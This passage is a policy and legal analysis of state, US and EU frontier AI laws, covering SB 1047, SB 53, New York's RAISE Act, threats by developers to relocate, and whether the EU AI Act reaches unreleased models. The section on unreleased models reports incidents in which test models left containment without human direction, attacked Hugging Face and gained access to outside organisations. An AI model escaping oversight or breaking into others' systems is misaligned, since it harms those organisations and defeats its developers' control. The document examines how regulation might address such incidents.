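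Small developers have a stronger reason to leave a regulated market. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, and a start-up with few customers in a state would lose little by leaving. Siegmann and Anderljung expect smaller firms to respond more strongly to the AI Act than large ones, perhaps by launching in other markets first. The US frontier laws partly address this problem by placing most duties on large developers.

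### One version for everyone, or two

A developer that stays in a strict market must also decide what to sell elsewhere, which Siegmann and Anderljung treat as a separate choice. The company can sell the compliant version everywhere. That saves it from maintaining two products, but it pays the running costs of compliance on every extra sale and may lose foreign customers who dislike that version. Or it can sell a second version abroad and pay for the duplication. It picks whichever option is more profitable outside the strict market.

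The cost of producing two versions depends mainly on when they have to separate, or "fork". In a late fork, the developer changes something near the end of production. When new European rules on driver assistance took effect in 2018, Tesla complied through a software update that reduced what its Autopilot could do in Europe, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A developer can likewise program a chatbot to tell only European users that they are talking to a machine. Developers can meet rules like these cheaply in one market, and the rules are unlikely to spread unless customers elsewhere come to expect the same.

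Early forking means changing something fundamental. If a law requires more representative training data, or a model that copes better with unfamiliar situations, the developer may have to collect new data and train again. Selling a laxer model abroad would then mean paying for two training runs. Siegmann and Anderljung expected many companies in that position to sell the compliant model everywhere. They thought a Brussels effect likely for some general-purpose models, provided that the final Act covered such models and that compliance required changes as early as pretraining.

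Forking also affects whether the developer stays in a market. A requirement that the developer can meet with a late change adds little to Cr, so it will stay even in a modest market, but a requirement that forces retraining raises Cr sharply. The rules most likely to spread beyond a large market are therefore also the most likely to push developers out of a small one.

Most of the duties in the US frontier laws don't require changes to the model, so developers can comply without making separate versions for different states. When a developer tests a model for catastrophic risks before release, it tests the model that everyone gets. Incident reports are easier to divide by state, since a developer could in principle report to California and not to other states.

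Privacy law offers some precedent for EU rules spreading abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 finding that 58 percent of popular websites gave American users the rights to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere, which only the EU's General Data Protection Regulation required. It is less certain that AI rules will spread in the same way. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that the AI Act is too procedural and open-ended to serve as a world standard, and that the AI market may not end up as concentrated in a few large companies as the internet economy. If he is right, the Act will have less influence abroad than its drafters hoped. It would still bind anyone who sells a general-purpose model in Europe, including developers that move elsewhere.

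### Josephson's estimates and the thresholds since enacted

Josephson wrote his paper in 2022, three years before SB 53, on a research fellowship at the University of Chicago. He estimated the chance that each of three kinds of California AI rule would produce a de facto California effect, in which companies follow the rule outside the state without any other government requiring it. His percentages are judgments he made by checking each rule against Bradford's five conditions.

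He gave a probability of about 80 percent to a rule requiring safety features in any model trained on Californians' personal information. Developers train large language models on text from all over the internet, and very little of it is labeled with the writer's state. A developer in London or New York could not filter out the Californians, so moving would not help. Data also enters at the start of the process, so a separate model for the rest of the world would require early forking. California also had the will and the staff, since its voters had strengthened the state's privacy law in 2020, by 56 percent to 44, and created an agency to enforce it.

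This link is clever because it doesn't depend on where the developer works or sells. By Bradford's account, though, the power to enforce the rule would still come from the market. A London developer with no customers in California could ignore it, since the state would have no sales to block.

For a rule based on training computation, Josephson put the chance at about 20 percent. He saw no difficulty with California's market or with setting up an enforcement agency, and he thought developers could not avoid the rule by moving if it applied to models wherever they were trained. But he saw little political demand for such a rule, because about an hour of searching turned up no serious public discussion of regulating models by size. He also thought developers could make a separate version for California late in development, because they routinely save copies of a model during training and could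 offer the state an earlier copy that was still below the threshold.

The first doubt is weaker now, because four states have since adopted the same computing threshold. Legislatures copying one another is a de jure effect, which Josephson was not estimating, but it shows that the political demand he could not find in 2022 existed by 2025.

His second doubt depends on how a statute is drafted. He imagined a law requiring certain safety features in any model above the threshold, which a copy from earlier in training would escape. SB 53's duties fall mostly on the company, so a developer that sold Californians a half-trained copy would still need a safety framework under the law. This workaround might work better in New York, where the law applies to particular models. A developer that built its full model elsewhere and offered New Yorkers only an earlier copy could argue that it had deployed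 no frontier model in the state. But its product would be worse than its competitors', which would reduce the profit it was trying to protect.

For the laws that states actually passed, 20 percent now looks much too low. A developer that publishes its framework for California has published it for everyone, so some de facto effect in other states is almost automatic. But the effect is shallow, because other states get only the document and whatever internal practices the developer adopts to make it true, and people there have no right to enforce either.

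Josephson's other 80 percent estimate was for a California version of the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by how risky their uses are. He relied heavily on Siegmann and Anderljung's analysis and added that two large markets with similar rules would reinforce each other. His estimate therefore depends on their analysis being right and on the EU having the influence that Crum doubts.

### Evading the rule, and playing regulators against one another

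The cost comparison leaves out the option of breaking the law. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold include it when they describe AI regulation in a single country as a game in several steps. The government decides whether to regulate, and companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement, perhaps by extending its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion. A company that finds the result too costly can still leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China.

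Evasion is attractive when the expected penalty is smaller than the cost of compliance. In the invented example, a developer facing a $600 million compliance bill and a likely $50 million in fines would keep selling and pay the fines rather than comply, move or withdraw. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation may be enough to make a company publish a document, particularly if the company cares about its reputation, but it is too small to enforce a duty that costs hundreds of millions. A strict deployment rule needs either much larger fines or the power to stop sales.

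Tying rules to the market also requires a regulator willing to enforce them. The GDPR applies to companies anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU, so moving to California doesn't free a company from it. Fines can reach 4 percent of turnover, and in 2021 Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million. But a company's choice of European headquarters helps determine which country enforces the law. Google and Facebook have theirs in Ireland, which gives the Irish regulator much of the responsibility for them. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that found 98 percent of the major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. Lancieri and colleagues say that tech companies had captured the Irish regulator, meaning that it served their interests over the public's.

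Lancieri and colleagues also raise the broader objection that governments compete to attract AI companies and investment, and companies can exploit this by playing them against each other. They read President Trump's January 2025 executive order, which rescinded several federal AI safety measures, as a possible invitation to companies to shift operations to the United States. Writing that year, they thought a Brussels effect for AI was unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because Meta and Apple had already delayed or avoided launching some AI models in Europe.

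This kind of bargaining can weaken even a deployment rule. California's legislators can't easily tell whether a developer that talks of investing elsewhere means it, so they may soften a law to secure investment that the law wouldn't have driven away.

*AI regulation* (2025), in which Lancieri and colleagues develop their model, describes a trade-off. Companies can exploit differences between governments' rules, but the market fragments if each government insists on its own rule everywhere. The article suggests that clubs of countries with similar interests may try to harmonize their rules. The American states with matching frontier AI laws already resemble such a club.

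## The case that strict rules drive developers away whatever their wording

In 2024, while California's legislature debated SB 1047, companies, investors and members of Congress warned that the bill would drive AI developers out of the state. Senator Wiener answered that developers would gain nothing by leaving, because the bill would still apply to them. He had in mind companies that move to escape a legal duty, while many of his opponents worried that the state would become a less attractive place to work and invest.

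### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing, along with some expensive fine-tuned versions. It defined a developer as whoever did that training and, like SB 53 a year later, did not mention California in that definition. Apart from an inflation index, the bill's definitions referred to the state only to describe critical infrastructure, whose loss had to have a debilitating effect "in the state". This linked one kind of harm to California without specifying where the developer had to be.

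Under the bill, a developer had to secure a model against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write and publish a safety protocol before training it. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. If the risk was unreasonable, the bill prohibited both release and such use. A laboratory that let only its own researchers use a model would therefore have had many of the same duties as one that sold it. Kohler (2024) wrote in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that the bill "looks principally to the development process", while other state AI bills dealt with harmful outputs.

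SB 1047 was also far stricter than SB 53. It required an annual outside audit. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

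The bill would have required courts to disregard a company's corporate structure if the company had arranged its affiliates to avoid liability unreasonably and the arrangement would frustrate recovery. This would have stopped a developer from leaving its liabilities in an empty subsidiary, but the developer could still have trained its next model in another state, such as Texas.

### The warnings and Wiener's reply

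Google claimed that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). More than 130 startup founders signed a letter against it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote in a letter published by the committee's Democrats that there was a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". She cited Meta, which had recently decided not to release some advanced models in Europe.

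In a letter to Wiener on August 21, OpenAI (2024) argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because risks such as biological weapons concern national security. OpenAI also quoted Lofgren's warning and added that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", but it did not say that the company itself would leave.

Wiener (2024) had already answered Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, writing that a developer's duties depended on "doing business in California" and not on being located there, so a company could avoid them only by giving up all its business in the world's fifth largest economy. He added that people had wrongly predicted departures over the state's privacy law too. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, he said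 in reply to OpenAI that it would not make sense for companies to leave, since the bill would still apply to them. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, reports that he called the prediction that companies would leave a "tired argument".

Wiener's reply answers the worry about incorporation well, because nothing in SB 1047 depended on a company's legal seat. Beyond that, it holds only if the bill contained the rule he described, and the text has no clause about doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, had pointed this out in a letter on August 2. The firm argued that state laws are presumed not to apply outside the state, so developers could avoid the bill's burdens by moving out. It also called the bill an unconstitutional burden on interstate trade, which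 is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill couldn't regulate anyone outside California.

Both sides were partly right. As with SB 53, a court would have had to decide where the conduct behind each duty takes place. A Texas developer with Californian customers could have escaped the duties on training and internal use more easily than the duty to assess a model before release. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August without a sentence about doing business in the state. Such a sentence would have settled what the bill meant, though not whether it was constitutional.

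### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous (Newsom 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He also complained that it ignored "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments".

In that complaint, Newsom meant the setting in which someone uses a system, such as a hospital or a homework app, not territory. He wasn't asking for a deployment rule, and a bill that satisfied him on this point could still have applied only to models built in California. He also wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted".

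Newsom did not mention companies leaving in his veto message. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and concluded that this created a responsibility to regulate them. He did worry about curtailing innovation, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the tech industry's objections. But the industry had also objected to the bill's liability rules, its vagueness and its effect on open-source models, so the veto doesn't show how much the talk of departures mattered.

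### How a state could lose developers without a legal reason to move

A state can lose AI development in ways that Wiener's reply doesn't address, and these provide the best case that strict rules drive developers away. The table lists six mechanisms, what each depends on, and whether it would operate under a pure deployment rule, which regulates only the models a company offers in the state.

| Mechanism | Depends mainly on | Under a pure deployment rule |
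|---|---|---|
| Duties on unreleased models | Scope | Does not operate |
| Easier enforcement against people and assets in the state | Strictness | Operates weakly between US states, more strongly across national borders |
| Staff following opportunity | Whether employers leave | Operates only if something else starts the departures |
| Founders choosing where to start | Reputation | Operates |
| Fear of later and stricter rules | Reputation | Operates |
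| Investors reading a law as a signal | Reputation | Operates |

Andreessen Horowitz's best argument against SB 1047 concerned its duties on unreleased models. The firm wrote that American regulation of technology has mostly begun when a product reaches consumers, but that the bill covered developers "even if they never commercialize or sell their AI model". The firm also expected developers to build elsewhere rather than install a shutdown capability before training, because hackers might exploit that capability. If such duties depend on where a model is built, a developer can escape them by moving, but a rule that covers only deployment doesn't impose them.

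Enforcement is different, because a state can most easily punish whoever is within its reach. Early versions of SB 1047 required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the tech industry group Chamber of Progress called this a "surefire way to force developers to flee California" and noted that perjury carries up to four years in prison. Legislators replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one that summer.

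Moving to Texas would give a company limited protection from California's courts. American states generally enforce one another's civil judgments, though courts have long recognized an exception for some penalties. A developer with Californian customers would also still have revenue in the state. A company in another country is harder to pursue. A $300 million fine might justify some effort to keep assets out of reach, but no company would relocate a laboratory to avoid SB 53's $1 million penalty.

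OpenAI's letter predicted that people would leave, but Wiener's reply was about companies. SB 1047 put no duties on ordinary engineers, so they would have left only for better work. Under a rule on development, the work might well be better in another state if laboratories moved their most advanced training there. Under a rule on deployment, an engineer who moved to Austin would mostly find employers who sold to Californians and had to follow the same law. Engineers can speed up a departure that is already happening, but they seem unlikely to start one.

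New companies are a more serious problem for Wiener's position, because their founders can start elsewhere without the expense of moving a laboratory. A coalition that included the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, warned legislators that SB 1047 could discourage startups from forming in California. It added that even "a marginal shift of AI startups" could hurt the state's budget, which relies on capital gains taxes.

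By August 2024, more than 850 Californian AI startups had raised $31 billion that year, according to the *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) from NVCA, the venture capital industry's lobby. If one in twenty had started elsewhere, California would have lost about 40 companies and, assuming they had raised the average amount, $1.5 billion of investment. These companies would not have appeared in news reports of businesses leaving the state, because they would never have been there.

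The bill didn't apply to most founders, which weakens this argument. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, stresses that only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold for training costs. Andreessen Horowitz replied that AI startups routinely spend more than that on training, and that several in its own portfolio had raised well over $100 million to pay for it. But NVCA's figures average about $36 million per company, for all purposes. A typical founder who avoided California because of SB 1047 would have been reacting to what the state might do later.

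That fear is reasonable, because an office and a trained staff are hard to relocate, and a legislature can tighten its rules after a company has invested in the state. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold every year from 2027, which Andreessen Horowitz called "far too much unchecked discretion". A deployment rule doesn't remove this fear, because a legislature that regulates releases now might regulate or tax laboratories later, and only companies with laboratories in the state would be exposed. This is probably the hardest argument for supporters of deployment rules to answer. They can point out that California had a reputation for heavy regulation long before 2024, and that 32 of the 50 leading AI companies were there anyway.

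An investor choosing between two similar startups may also treat a strict law, without reading it closely, as a sign of how the government will behave for the next ten years. Andreessen Horowitz argued that California already had a poor reputation among businesses. It said that the state ranked ninth for new tech businesses in 2023, that San Francisco and San Jose were losing tech jobs, and that Apple, HP and Tesla had moved their headquarters or built major sites elsewhere. None of these facts isolates the effect of a law. The headline the firm cites about HP's successor company attributes its move to Houston to lower costs and recruitment.

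Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows toward regulated markets. But much of the research he draws on about regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and factories are harder to move than AI startups.

The three mechanisms that depend on reputation also depend on how a state's rules compare with those of other states. If only California has a frontier AI law, a nervous founder can choose any of the other 49 states. Once New York and Illinois have similar laws, a founder who avoids California for this reason would have to avoid them too. A legislature worried about its reputation therefore gains more from acting alongside other states, or from requiring less of developers, than from rewording its territorial clause.

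### The same warning to national governments

Companies also tell national governments that AI work could go elsewhere. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the coming AI Act. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas", and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. Anthropic was complaining about a shortage of electricity, not safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites both remarks.

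The meaning of each remark depends on what the rule covers. The AI Act applies where a product is released, so OpenAI could have escaped it only by withdrawing its products from the EU. Electricity is a real reason to build elsewhere, because a data center has to be where the power is.

Abiri writes mainly about what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win a race for AI. Each government loosens its rules for fear that a rival will get ahead, which gives the rival a stronger reason to do the same. His American examples include President Trump's 2025 decision to rescind the previous administration's safeguards. His main Chinese example is the 2023 rules for generative AI, from which the government dropped a draft requirement that companies obtain a license in advance. If every country loosens its rules, none gains a lasting lead and all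 face more danger.

Threats to relocate can set off the same process. A company building a single laboratory can warn every government it deals with that it may build elsewhere. Suppose Britain weakens a rule to attract the laboratory, and the company tells France. France then weakens its own rule, which removes Britain's advantage. The laboratory may end up where it would have gone anyway, but both countries now have weaker rules.

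Abiri also doubts that countries would gain much even if they did pull ahead. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If capabilities spread that quickly, a country that drops its rules gets only a brief lead. But this argument doesn't apply to a government that wants a laboratory for its jobs and tax revenue, which are local however fast the technology spreads.

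His claim that the pressure to deregulate affects governments everywhere also needs qualifying. The pressure is real, but governments can resist it. China kept its security assessments and algorithm filings, and the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, while this race was supposedly at its height. He also acknowledges that the evidence about China's motives is circumstantial, because Beijing deliberates in private.

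Companies can cite competition with China against a strict federal law as well as against state laws. In 2024 OpenAI told California that Congress should regulate frontier models. The following March, it told the federal government that a patchwork of state laws risked undermining American leadership, and it proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and federal agencies. Both times it cited competition with China.

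### Why a threat can work even if nobody would carry it out

A company's warning that it will leave can sway a legislator even if she thinks it will probably stay. Suppose she values the safety benefit of a strict clause at $50 million and thinks losing a major laboratory would cost the state $1 billion. She should then drop the clause if she thinks it raises the chance of losing the laboratory by more than 5 percentage points. A company that has no intention of moving only has to convince her of that small increase in risk. She can't easily check the warning, because the company knows far better than she does what a move would cost.

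She also has a political reason to make the same choice. Voters will notice if a laboratory closes and may blame her, but nobody will thank her for an accident that didn't happen.

A company risks very little by threatening to leave, and it seldom has to prove that it meant it. If the legislature softens the bill or the governor vetoes it, as happened with SB 1047, the company stays and nobody finds out what it would have done. OpenAI took even less risk, because it predicted that unnamed engineers and entrepreneurs would leave, which could still have been right if the bill had become law and OpenAI had stayed in San Francisco.

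Repetition also made the risk of developers leaving look better established. OpenAI quoted Lofgren, and other House Democrats used her words about incorporating elsewhere in their own letter, which supporters of the bill rebutted in *Setting the Record Straight*. The three letters relied on a single claim about this risk. Lofgren's example, Meta's decision about Europe, involved market withdrawal, not relocation.

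Legislators can more confidently discount a warning that developers will leave under a deployment rule, because a company would gain little by moving. They can't discount it completely, because a founder might still avoid the state for its reputation. They can ask for evidence that costs money to produce, such as a signed lease on a laboratory in Austin, which would be a more reliable sign of a company's plans than a letter to a senator.

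### What the companies did when weaker laws passed

SB 53 offers a partial test of which feature of SB 1047 provoked the warnings. Neither text ties the developer's duties to activity in California, but SB 53 is less strict. It dropped the outside audit, the prohibition on releasing dangerous models and the penalties based on training costs.

Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047 after legislators amended it, and it endorsed SB 53. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but both companies have published compliance frameworks under SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026). Both also expressed support for New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, while continuing to ask for a federal law. The RAISE Act expressly covers models developed in New York, so a company worried mainly about scope should have disliked it more than SB 53.

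This suggests that the companies' main concern was how much the law required. The comparison is imperfect because the politics had also changed. Senator Scott Wiener's office's *What They Are Saying* presents SB 53 as enacting the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened. OpenAI and Google were also lobbying in Washington against separate state rules for frontier models, and Google explicitly asked for federal preemption, in which a national law would displace those rules. A company that hopes Congress will soon override a state's law has little reason to move to avoid it.

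Illinois may provide a better test, since from 2028 its law will require the annual outside audit that California dropped.

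## The case for covering development as well as release

A deployment rule gives a laboratory no reason to move because it does not cover most of the laboratory's work until a model goes on sale. Some lawmakers and researchers consider this gap the rule's main defect. They argue that a model can do serious harm before its developer offers it to anyone, so a law that takes effect only at release may apply too late or not at all.

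### How an unreleased model can do harm

AI models can cause harm during testing, before they are released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (MLex, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google described a similar incident in September.

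Someone can also steal a model before release. Anyone who copies its weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A rule that applied only from release would not require the developer to protect the weights before then.

Developers often use a model internally for months before selling it. Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. It also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Commercial pressure helps keep that gap short, since customers won't pay for a model they can't use. But a developer could decide to keep its strongest model for its own research and sell weaker ones, and a rule that covered only release wouldn't require it to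 tell anyone about the stronger model.

A model that a developer does not release could still affect the ones it sells. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on the company's Gemini models, has made training those models more efficient. A regulator's test of a finished product may not reveal a fault introduced by an unreleased model that helped write the product's training code or data.

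A deployment rule handles this last problem better than the others, because the regulator can at least examine the released model. A stolen model or an escaped agent may cause harm before any release, and the developer may then scrap the model.

Other laws apply to such accidents but are poorly suited to them. Criminal hacking laws usually require intent, which a developer whose agent escaped by accident would lack. The EU's Product Liability Directive lets manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares this raises the question of whether "I didn't want this to happen" is a sufficient defense.

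### The European inquiry

The EU's AI Act applies mainly from release onward and excludes earlier research and testing, so the incidents happened at the stage where its coverage is least clear. The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by July 31, two days before it gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. In late August, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies around the world.

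The two companies had also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* states that the office asked the companies to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessments and security as a result.

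On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. That was still the position on December 6, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act extends that far.

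### Two readings of the research exclusion

Lawyers who read the exclusion broadly base their reading on the type of law the Act is. Gori calls it "product legislation", built around placing a product on the market or putting it into service, and a model still in testing has reached neither stage. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, also states that the duties for general-purpose models apply once the provider has placed the models on the market.

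The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as something a developer does to gather data about a system outside the laboratory. An agent that breaks into a real company's computers is outside the laboratory, but an escape that nobody planned doesn't fit the rest of that definition well.

Those who read the exclusion narrowly have two main arguments. The first is that release determines which models the Act covers, but the provider of a covered model must answer for the model's whole history. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an escape from testing in May, which assumes the Act applied to the test.

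This argument works best for a model that the developer later sells in Europe. If the model that escaped never reaches the market, the Commission needs another argument. Pistillo warns against confusing the duties that apply to a covered model before release with the question of whether the Act covers a model that stays in-house.

Its second argument is that using a model internally can count as placing it on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, this happens when a company uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. Pistillo also cites the recitals, under which a developer that builds its model into a system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Staff usually use a model through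 a system such as a coding assistant or research agent, so this reading would cover most internal use.

The Commission told MLex that internal use such as the two companies' testing "might" count as market placement and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this didn't provide enough legal certainty. He wants the Commission to clarify its reading and thinks legislators would have to update the Act if the broad reading of the exclusion were right.

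Even on the Commission's reading, location matters, because a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use "in the Union". OpenAI and Anthropic both have their head offices in San Francisco. The table shows how the Act's duties for general-purpose models would apply to an unreleased model.

| The unreleased model | If the exclusion is broad | If the exclusion is narrow |
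|---|---|---|
| Is still in training or testing | Not covered | Covered if the developer later releases it in the EU |
| Runs a coding assistant for staff in Dublin | Not covered | Covered |
| Runs the same assistant for staff in San Francisco only | Not covered | Possibly covered, if people in the EU use its output or a product sold there depends on it |
| Was built and put to use solely for scientific research | Not covered | Not covered |

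The last row depends on what "scientific" means, which the Act doesn't define. The Act contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research, and Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research means work under controlled conditions on less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, a small model trained with a deliberate flaw so that researchers can study it would be exempt, but a model used to make the next commercial model train faster would not. Pistillo admits that size is an uncertain guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but clearly scientific.

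The narrow reading of the exclusion fits the law's purpose better. If the exclusion covered everything before release, a developer could run its most dangerous model for years without any duty under the Act, while a company selling a much weaker one would have to comply. But a court might decide that the text doesn't support the Commission's reading. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. The Court could get the chance to do so if one of the companies appealed a fine.

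The penalties also work best against released models. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing, but such a request achieves little if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can say it has shut the model down and now uses another. The remaining penalty is a fine of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, which could reach $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion.

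### What the American laws require before release

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use and requires large developers to manage and report the risks from it. This avoids the European dispute over whether an internal tool, such as a coding assistant for employees, counts as a product on the market.

The law is weaker on accidents. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. Two other clauses cover actual catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone. The developer would still have to describe in its framework how it manages such risks, so California would probably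 learn about the precautions but not necessarily about the break-in.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act addressed the case in which an unreleased model trains a released one through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. The act treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment dropped this clause when it aligned New York's definitions with California's.

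New York's territorial wording may leave a gap in coverage. Suppose a developer trains a large model in California, never uses it in New York, and sells New Yorkers only a distilled version that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The original act would have covered the distilled version as soon as the developer offered it in New York. The amended act may cover neither model, because the large one has no link to New York and the small one is below the threshold. California's SB 53 still covers the developer because it trained the large model, but New York can't enforce that law.

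### Why these duties are the easiest to escape

The cost of complying for unreleased models, Cu, was the only cost in the earlier comparison that a developer could avoid by moving while keeping all its customers. Wider coverage of unreleased models raises this cost.

Developers can escape some of these duties much more easily than others. If a duty depends on where the chips are, a developer can rent chips elsewhere without moving its researchers. A duty on internal use applies where the people using the model work, so a developer can escape it only by relocating researchers or denying them access. A state that wants to cover unreleased models is therefore less likely to see developers avoid its rules if it regulates what local staff do with the models rather than local data centers.

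The same problem could arise within a company. If the EU's AI Act covers internal systems that staff use in Dublin but not those that staff use in San Francisco, a developer can avoid this coverage by giving its European employees only the public model. That would make Dublin a worse place to do research, even though no one has to relocate.

California has the most laboratories, so rules on development would cover more of them there than in any other state, but California could also lose the most if laboratories moved to avoid the rules. A state with no laboratories could impose very strict duties on development without losing any, because the duties would apply to no one.

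Strict rules on AI development in California would also protect people elsewhere. If a laboratory in San Francisco loses control of an agent, the victim could be a company in Germany, where one incident reported in September occurred. The jobs and tax revenue from development are mostly local, so a legislature that considers only its own residents will tend to regulate development less than the rest of the world would like.

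The risk that developers will leave California looks small for now, because SB 53's duties on internal use mostly require work that they would probably do anyway. Developers would be more likely to leave if a rule made them wait before using their newest models internally. If internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones, a two-month wait would eliminate that lead, while a rival in another state would keep its own.

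### Making release depend on how the developer built the model

A government can regulate development wherever it happens by making good practice during development a condition of sale. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the AI Act requires developers to evaluate advanced models and assess their safeguards before placing them on the EU market.

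The conditions start to apply well before the sale. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. A provider that plans to place such a model on the European market must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The provider must also assess risks that arise from development as well as from use, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft. These duties are in addition to the training records described earlier, and they apply wherever the developer works.

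OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also report how they have used the model to develop or evaluate other models, and which AI systems they plan to use to develop it further over the next six months. A regulator could build on this by requiring developers to report every model used to build a product, which would reveal some unreleased models.

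Release conditions don't cover a developer that never sells in the market. They also don't cover a model that a developer abandons after an accident and never uses to build anything it sells. The company-wide deployment rule described earlier would cover the abandoned model, but only if the developer has a product in the market. As with any deployment rule, a developer can avoid it by withdrawing from the market.

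The regulator may also find out too late. It might learn that a developer tested a model carelessly only when it reads the records, a year after the model escaped. It also depends on the developer for those records. In an open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society and other groups warn that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results itself.

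### Regulating the companies that supply computing

Owners of large data centers can see some of what a developer does before release. Heim and colleagues propose that these owners keep records of their biggest customers, help verify what those customers report, secure the systems they host and, in some cases, cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

A large training run is hard to hide from the company that hosts it. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations occupies 30,000 chips for about 96 days. The hosting company would know who had rented them, even if the customer told the government nothing. Chips are also harder to move than engineers, and the company that owns them usually has other customers and assets that a government can reach.

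SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, ask whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using. SB 53 does not impose these duties.

A single state can't do much by putting a duty on computing suppliers, since a developer in San Francisco can rent from a data center in Texas that California doesn't regulate. A national government covers far more of the available computing, but developers can still rent abroad. And Google trains on its own chips in its own data centers, so no outside supplier would be checking on it.

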